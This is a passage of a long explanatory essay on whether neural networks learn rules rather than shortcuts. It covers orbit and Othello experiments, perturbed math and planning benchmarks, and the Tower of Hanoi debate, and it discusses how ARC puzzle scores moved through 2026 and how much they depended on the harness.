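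F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. People can also use the law to answer questions unrelated to a planet's next position.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that already uses Newton's law.

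The network did badly. When a program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers, it found nonsense, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) regardless of distance. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. A simple statistical method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

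In a similar test on the board game Othello, models trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This suggests that such networks learn only as much about the position as their original task requires.

The orbit network might likewise have had no use for forces, since an ellipse is enough to predict an orbit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated this by changing how the network received its data. The original software had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the training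 data, so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then measured how accurately they could read various quantities from its internal activity:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

From two positions, the network can work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is what Newton's method needs. With a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to the path and continue it. The long-memory version also made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Fitting an ellipse is close to using Kepler's first law, which is itself a rule, even if it looks like a shortcut to someone hoping for Newton's law.

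This doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. In the new experiment the sun's pull was the same in every system, so the force depended only on distance, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment. Liu and colleagues also showed only that the force could be read from the network's activity. They did not alter that activity to see whether the predictions changed, as the researchers did with Texas and California. Still, the experiment shows that small changes in the input can determine which regularity a network learns.

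Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text contained plenty of physics. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. The results are better evidence that the models failed to recognise where Newton's law applied than that they couldn't apply it.

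### From one mechanism to a whole system

On the tasks tested, these experiments show that networks can learn rules that nobody built in, so it is false that they only ever memorise or match patterns. A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law that generated its data, so we can't tell from high accuracy alone which rule it follows, if any.

Such cases don't support a general conclusion about AI, partly because researchers publish the ones they manage to explain. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also applied it to a simplified copy of the model, which replaces the original neurons with 30 million features and doesn't reproduce the model exactly.

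Some researchers have also changed what they want from such work. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, described how his team had turned to more practical goals, using tasks relevant to the safety of today's models.

The models in the most detailed studies are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered without writing out their reasoning. A model that adds two long numbers in a chain of thought can work column by column. It may still use a bag of heuristics to add the digits in each column, but the overall procedure is the one taught in school. Children also follow that procedure while recalling from memory that 6 + 9 is 15. We therefore can't conclude from a shortcut inside one step that a system is unable to follow rules, or from a rule in one circuit that it follows rules everywhere.

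## Do models fail when a familiar problem is changed?

Looking inside a network is slow and explains only small parts of what a large model does. Researchers can run an easier test using only the model's answers. They take a problem that models can solve, change its surface details but keep its logic, and check whether accuracy falls. A model that follows the logic should do as well as before, while one that matches each question to similar ones in its training data should do worse.

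Comparing a model's accuracy on the original and changed problems is fair only if the changed ones are no harder. Some of the best-known experiments also made the problems longer or more confusing, so a fall in accuracy could have several causes.

### Five small kiwis

In October 2024 a team at Apple published the most famous test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 school word problems from the GSM8K test into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and a version with one added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

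In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
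|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Changing the names and numbers lowered the stronger models' scores only slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider the drop statistically significant for most of the 25 models, but they accept that it isn't significant under a different test that some critics prefer. Adding conditions lowered the weaker models' scores sharply, but it also made the questions harder. For example, one question about the cost of a phone call gained a third price band and a discount.

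The irrelevant clause is better evidence because it adds no work to the problem, and it lowered the score of every model in the table by at least 15 points. For several models, the drop persisted even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models copy reasoning steps from their training data, where a remark about some of the fruit usually calls for a subtraction. Word problems normally contain only what the solver needs, so subtraction is an understandable guess. But some of the errors are harder to excuse. When o1-preview was given the current prices of school supplies and told that prices were 10% lower last year, it cut the current prices by 10%.

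These scores show that the models of 2024 were easy to mislead, but they don't measure how a model from 2026 would do on the kiwi problem. Planning puzzles give a more recent picture, because researchers have given the same kind of test to successive generations of models.

### Blocks with meaningless names

In the puzzle Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2023, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the words for actions and conditions with uninformative ones. With random strings, the disguise might look like this:

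```
ordinary     stack(a, b)   allowed if   holding(a)   clear(b)
disguised    qzv(a, b)     allowed if   mrl(a)       tpk(b)
```

Every plan that works in the original version also works in the disguised one. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through the possible actions, does equally well on both because it ignores what the names mean. Some early language models solved none of the disguised tasks.

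Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tracked this weakness across several generations of models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added models from 2026. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, and a second version of each task with random strings for names. Their block puzzles have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

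| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 lost everything when the names went, GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%.

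Gemini's chains of thought show that, even with the names disguised, it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, but it never recognised the remaining four. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If memory of familiar puzzles had kept its results up, the total should have fallen less in the domains it recognised. The names still helped, since without them Gemini wrote far longer chains of thought, some of which hit the limit of 65,536 tokens.

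Scores on PlanBench itself are less consistent. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks on its own, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 100% when it translated the tasks into a formal language for a classical planner. The disguised names are probably not the main reason for its low score, because it did even worse (21.3%) on Depots, a PlanBench domain with ordinary names. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the four PlanBench domains, compared with about 28% for GPT-5.4, which suggests that the models differed in how much they reasoned before answering. The scores are also somewhat noisy because another language model graded the plans, and its scores for the same GPT-5.4 plans differed by six points between rounds.

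Renaming can still greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 block puzzles with more and more of the names replaced, and told it to return only the plan. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. Forty puzzles are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, but each puzzle's structure stayed the same, so any real loss must come from the names.

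The best language models of 2026 can plan with bare symbols, although the early scores on disguised blocks looked like strong evidence that language models can't. Meaningful names still help these models, much as they help a person reading a computer program, but the models no longer need them.

### Longer numbers

Another way to change a problem without changing its rule is to make it longer. Multiplying twenty-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two-digit numbers, but the method is the same.

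In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) used this test to challenge a paper that presented a language model as able to multiply without a calculator. The model, MathGLM, which had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 50 million arithmetic examples, got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy declined as the numbers got larger. Marcus pointed out that 47323 × 19223 is 909690029 and any other answer is wrong. A pocket calculator would score 100% at every length because it uses the multiplication algorithm. He concluded that MathGLM generalised by similarity to its training examples and that a language model "never induces such an algorithm".

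The scores are real, but they don't show that the models lack an algorithm for multiplication. We'd expect a steady decline on longer numbers from a system with no algorithm, and also from one that has the algorithm but sometimes makes mistakes. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. A solver that knew the method perfectly but got 0.3% of these steps wrong would get the whole answer right about 86% of the time. With eight-digit numbers there are about 128 steps, and its score would fall to 68%.

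MathGLM was also small, even for 2023. Long plans test a similar ability in newer models, because one illegal step makes a whole plan invalid, just as one wrong digit makes a product wrong. In the experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, the models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps. Planning is a different task from multiplication, but these results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model on its own can't carry out a long procedure exactly.

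### The Illusion of Thinking

The argument about length became a public controversy in June 2025, when another Apple team tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Tower of Hanoi became the most famous of the four. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

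The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Three further results seemed to point to something worse than tiredness with long lists:

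- As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.
- Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The models failed at about the same size when they only had to follow instructions.
- Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people share a boat. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves.

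Because the models wrote out their moves, the depth limit on a single forward pass can't explain these failures.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributes the models' failures to the experiment. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 32,767 moves, which would take over 160,000 tokens even at five tokens a move, and Apple allowed 64,000. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs need a boat that holds four people and Apple's held three. Lawsen also found that the same models could write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi completely. He questions whether such tests can tell the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer.

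Apple's researchers accepted part of this. In a revised version, they removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they replied that the models fail long before they reach their output limit. In an eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. As for programs, they compare the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student can work it out.

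Both sides are partly right. Output limits and unsolvable puzzles made the results on the largest cases unreliable, but they don't explain a failure on a river crossing that takes 11 moves. And a model that can write the right program clearly has the rule in some form, even if it can't apply it a thousand times without running the program.

### How small errors add up

A little arithmetic shows how a model could know the rule and still collapse. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^n − 1 for n disks. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of one another, then

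chance of a perfect solution = p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

(The zeros in the table are rounded.) A model that gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right almost always solves the puzzle with five disks, usually fails with ten and almost never succeeds with fifteen, although it follows the same rule throughout. A sudden collapse does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the rule. Modest improvements can also look like breakthroughs, since cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the chance of solving ten disks from 36% to 90%.

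The same arithmetic applies to people. A child can learn the rule for Tower of Hanoi, but few adults could write out all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk solution without a mistake. We'd blame lost concentration rather than conclude that they had never understood the puzzle.

The calculation doesn't explain everything Apple found. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, which implies an error rate of no more than about 0.2% per move. At that rate, the typical first mistake in a failed eight-disk run would come after move 100, but it came around move 40. Claude's mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. With 12 disks, it failed before move 50, sooner than it did with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 choose its most probable token every time, to remove chance, and its accuracy still collapsed. This shows that random choice isn't the main cause, though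 the most probable token can also be wrong.

### A million moves without a mistake

The arithmetic depends on distinguishing failures of competence from failures of reliability. In the first, the solver lacks the rule or can't apply it to some kind of case, while in the second it usually applies the rule correctly but sometimes slips. You can often tell them apart by repeating the problem. Occasional slips vary from one attempt to the next, so a vote among several attempts removes most of them. A missing rule tends to produce the same wrong answer every time, in which case voting doesn't help.

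Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to Tower of Hanoi. Their system gives each move to a fresh run of a language model, which receives only what it needs for that one step. Ordinary software discards answers with warning signs such as a broken format, and keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts agree with each other (the worst case), then

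chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

Suppose p is 99%. With a lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about once in a million moves. A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of a perfect run is only 34%. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. In practice, the system completed more than a million moves without an error. Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small models without a chain of thought were good enough.

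This is strong evidence that models collapsed on Tower of Hanoi mostly because they were unreliable. But the system succeeds because software keeps track of the position, counts the votes and starts each step fresh. The researchers also decided in advance what counts as a step. The experiment therefore shows that models can execute a long plan with help, but it doesn't show how well they would find one.

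Voting makes things worse if p is below one half. With p at 40% and a required lead of three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this happens in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of counters have to swap places. They gave the models the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors at any step. In Checkers Jumping, it got most steps right almost every time, but it got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time.

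GPT-5.2, working one step at a time with votes, shows how odd the result can look:

| Counters on each side | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Length can't explain the failure, because the model solved the puzzle with 288 moves and failed the one with 255. At some positions it made the same mistake repeatedly. The lookahead method corrected most of these mistakes. When the votes differ, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the method combines the predictions. The model had the strategy, but at certain positions it couldn't apply it to a single move on its own.

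Hard steps therefore fall between the two kinds of failure. They are systematic, like a gap in competence, but they disappear when the model has more context. They also differ between models, which suggests they are quirks of training rather than a limit of neural networks in general. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might have had fewer hard steps with more reasoning.

### Can data alone teach a syllogism?

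In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (June 2026), Dong, Jamnik and Liò go much further than Apple did. They argue that no amount of training data can make a network fully logical, even about syllogisms. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Aristotle's four kinds of statement ("all are", "none are", "some are" and "some are not") can combine in 256 ways, of which 24 are valid. Dong and colleagues use "symbolic-level" reasoning to mean recognising every valid form and constructing a counterexample to every invalid one, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

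The paper gives two main reasons why learning from examples must fall short:

1. Training data can't keep the valid forms apart. From "all A are B" and "all B are C" it follows that all A are C, and also (if there are any As) that some A are C. A language model divides a total probability of 100% among the possible next words, so it can't give 100% to both "all" and "some".
2. Learning straight from premises to conclusions sets two goals that conflict. To recognise things, a network should fill in what is missing, as we do when we see a cat behind a fence. To reason, it must add nothing to the premises.

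In the first experiment, GPT-5 judged all 256 forms in each of four wordings, which ranged from ordinary words to long random strings. Between 98.0% and 100% of its judgements were correct, but the judgement and the explanation were both correct in only 90% to 93% of cases. With random strings, all 256 judgements were correct, but 25 of the explanations were wrong.

The other experiments used Euler Net, a small image network that receives each premise as a picture of two coloured circles. It scored 99.8% on its standard test and 56% on randomly drawn circles. After 19 rounds of retraining on its own mistakes, it reached 97.8%. On a new test built from word meanings, the retrained version scored 76% overall, with perfect scores on eight of the 24 valid forms. It also handled half-circles inconsistently, sometimes completing them and sometimes ignoring them. Dong and colleagues argue that closing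 each such gap with new examples opens another.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. Euler Net clearly learned something more fragile than the rule, and GPT-5 sometimes gave a right answer for a wrong reason. But the argument about probabilities relies on equating a model's choice of the next word with its judgement of which conclusions are valid. A model can write "all" and then add that "some" follows too, or judge each conclusion separately, as GPT-5 did in the experiment. GPT-5's judgements also got no worse when random strings replaced ordinary words, though we'd expect them to if it relied on familiar wording.

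The paper adds that training stops once accuracy reaches 100%, so a model could never progress from giving right answers to reasoning correctly. The small network that learned to add on a circle is a counterexample, because it switched to its general method when it was already answering every training example correctly. Developers can also reward both the steps of an argument and its conclusion, for instance with a proof checker. The evidence for conflicting goals comes mainly from one small image network, and showing that training is difficult doesn't prove that it's impossible.

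Dong and colleagues criticize learning from examples, which they hold to a standard of perfection in both verdicts and explanations. They don't claim that neural networks are inherently incapable of logic, and they have built one that solves syllogisms without any training data, by arranging spheres to satisfy the premises.

People would struggle to meet that standard, because their knowledge of the world also interferes with their logic. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but the mistake is easy to miss because the conclusion is true. If an occasional lapse like this showed that a reasoner had no grasp of logic, we would have to say the same of most people.

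## Did the tests built to expose the missing ingredient expose it?

Tests that alter familiar problems can only measure how far a model's existing skill extends. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted to measure how well a system handles problems that are new to it. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule. People found them fairly easy but neural networks failed them, so critics of deep learning often cited ARC as evidence that the networks lack something essential. Two harder versions followed, and by December 2026 neural networks scored high on all three.

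### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers' intelligence.

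Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified form, the score for one task is

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen scope. Suppose two systems start out knowing equally little about a card game and reach the same standard. If one needed 50 hands and the other 5,000, the first is more intelligent. Generalisation difficulty is high when the shortest program that handles the practice cases fails on the test cases, so that finding the simplest fit isn't enough.

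Chollet offered this as a useful definition, not as the only valid one, and accepted that measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical. ARC avoids this problem by limiting the knowledge a solver needs. The puzzles use no language and rely only on ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

### A puzzle and the program that solves it

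An ARC puzzle gives about three examples of its rule, each a pair of coloured grids, and the solver has to get every cell of a new grid right. In one of Chollet's examples, the input contains several small shapes, and the output is the shape that appears most often. A short program can do this:

```
shapes   = objects(grid)           find the separate shapes
patterns = move_to_corner(shapes)  ignore where each one sits
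winner   = mostcommon(patterns)    pick the one that occurs most
output   = draw(winner)            make a grid of just that shape
```

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a language of 160 functions for ARC puzzles, including "objects" and "mostcommon". The other two names stand in for slightly longer steps. The language came with 400 human-written programs, each of which solves one training puzzle.

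Programs like this suit ARC because they need few examples. Three pairs of grids are far too little data to train a network on a new rule in the usual way. But very few short programs turn all three inputs into the right outputs, so one that does has a good chance of expressing the rule. Chollet warned, however, that the simplest such program is not always the right one.

The right program is hard to find because 160 functions allow about 655 million sequences of four steps and about 10^22 sequences of ten, even before deciding what each function applies to. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), Chollet suggested from the start that a neural network could guide the search towards promising programs. He thought deep learning was useful but lacked this search, and he wrote in 2019 that it could not make meaningful progress on ARC on its own.

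### From 5% to 95.8%

For several years the results supported Chollet. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, was a hand-coded program that searched by brute force and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, according to *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (2021). Language models improved from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024). Specialised systems did better. During the 2024 contest the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that the vast majority of entrants used neural networks.

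In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 budget, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. Case and Danger explain that its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on the new test.

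| Date | Test | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% | Under $10,000 in total |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, more computing | 87.5% | Thousands of dollars per puzzle |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% | |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle, no internet |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% | Public puzzles, under $8 each |
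| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% | Private puzzles, no internet |

The conditions matter because the puzzles come in three sets. Anyone can study the public set. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, uses a semi-private set for commercial models and a fully private set for contest entries. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) lists the contest's limits as two attempts at each answer, four modest graphics cards, and 12 hours for 240 puzzles. That averages three minutes per puzzle, not much more than the median of 2.3 minutes people spent on an attempt.

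The 75% in the table is therefore not directly comparable with the other scores. The company Poetiq got it using software that had the model write code for each puzzle, ran the code, and had the model correct its mistakes, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The 95.8% comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. For the latest contest result, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%.

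### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out both by pressing buttons and seeing what happens, and then win.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses scoring that follows Chollet's definition more closely than earlier versions did. It measures action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs to solve a game it has never seen. To beat the test, a system must use no more moves than people do, averaged over all the private games. A system that finds a solution only after thousands of random moves scores badly.

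People could solve every game, while the leading models in March scored under 1%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still below 1% in May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then climbed quickly, but they depended heavily on the harness.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | About three times higher |
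| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | |

Mowshowitz gives the 79% for Fable 5.2, and Faisal's December report puts it at 81.2%.

### What the adapted harness changes

In the standard harness, a model can keep notes for later moves but loses the chain of thought behind them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to this and to the harness cutting off the oldest part of a long game. OpenAI's own set-up kept the chain of thought between moves and summarised the oldest material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize later built a similar version, the Provider Adapter, and now publishes its scores alongside those from the standard harness.

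ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the adapter made a large difference even with extra reasoning switched off. Astra scored 96.7% with it and 35.2% without it. The full run cost $26,098 with the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting, while the run that got the best score with the adapter cost $18,817.

The network's weights were the same in both cases, so the missing 37 points can't be due to an inability to work out a game's rules. Astra did much worse when it lost its reasoning after every move. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also struggle.

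There is still a case for the standard harness. ARC Prize points out that it provides all the information needed to solve each game, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. A standard harness also allows fair comparisons between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

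### How Chollet's view moved

After o3's result, Chollet changed his assessment of what such models could do. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and not merely the product of brute-force computing. Willison quotes him as saying, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

But he kept his argument about programs. Another passage from the same announcement describes o3 as "a form of deep learning-guided program search". On this view, the model searches through possible chains of thought, each a program written in ordinary language. A developer's blog post, also titled *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, reproduces the passage.

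This is a much broader use of the word "program". The programs of 2019 used a fixed set of functions, and a computer could run them and check the result exactly. A chain of thought has no such guarantee. If a chain of thought counts as a program, saying that deep learning needs program search is close to saying that a model needs to think before it answers. That is true for hard problems, but it is a much weaker criticism because a network can learn to do so.

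ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, also had to revise a prediction about ARC-AGI-3. Before the launch, its researchers expected that "action efficiency would remain a dividing line between humans and AI". They thought a model might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation's report, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls this "a material milestone" but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

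ARC Prize had stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so this caution was not a late change of standards. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether a system can come up with genuinely new ideas.

### A symbolic solver for a fraction of a cent

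AlexNot, the cheap solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network, looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's example grids. A program, plus corrections for any mistakes it makes, can replace the grids, so AlexNot scores each program by the combined length of the two. It starts with many candidate programs, changes them at random, keeps those with the shortest combined length, and repeats. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as shapes and movement guide the search.

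AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of the 120 public puzzles. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. The combined entry, which paired AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24%, but that was on the private puzzles, so the difference between the two scores isn't an exact measure of how much AlexNot added.

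Another small experiment suggests that symbolic search can find some answers that a network misses. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a language model wrote short programs for 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and solved two. A genetic algorithm then modified the programs without further help from the model and solved four more.

Solving a few puzzles with little computation is weak evidence of ability, because nobody has shown that AlexNot would solve most of the remaining 104 puzzles given more time. A longer search helps only if it can reach the solution, and each extra step in a program multiplies the number of candidate programs. By the end of 2026, a neural system running on the contest's limited hardware had scored over 91%.

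Neural methods can be cheap too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, for a total of 67 cents. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, higher than AlexNot and NVARC together.

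Chollet's formula for efficiency divides skill by prior knowledge and experience. He treats computing, time and energy as separate matters, so a program that uses little of them isn't necessarily efficient in his sense. AlexNot had almost no experience, but its designers gave it substantial prior knowledge in the form of pattern detectors. A language model starts with less built-in knowledge of this kind but trains on trillions of words. Without a way to measure both systems on one scale, we can't tell which is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

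The answer also depends on whether we count moves or energy. Astra needed about half as many moves as the typical person in ARC-AGI-3, but it clearly used far more energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's run cost far more, though that price covers more than electricity.

### Did failure show that a component was missing?

Some researchers took the low scores as evidence of a missing ingredient. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) argues that nothing built into neural networks requires them to be systematic, and that their persistent difficulty with ARC is "precisely what the present analysis predicts". When the paper appeared, that difficulty was already disappearing on the first two versions of the test.

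Models have scored low on ARC for several different reasons. GPT-4o probably did badly on ARC-AGI-1 because it answered without much reasoning. That was a real deficiency, and long chains of thought fixed much of it. o3 used long chains of thought and still scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Later models that were also built on neural networks and chains of thought scored over 90%, so o3's failure did not reveal a limit of that approach. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous". OpenAI later tripled the score by changing two settings, without changing the model.

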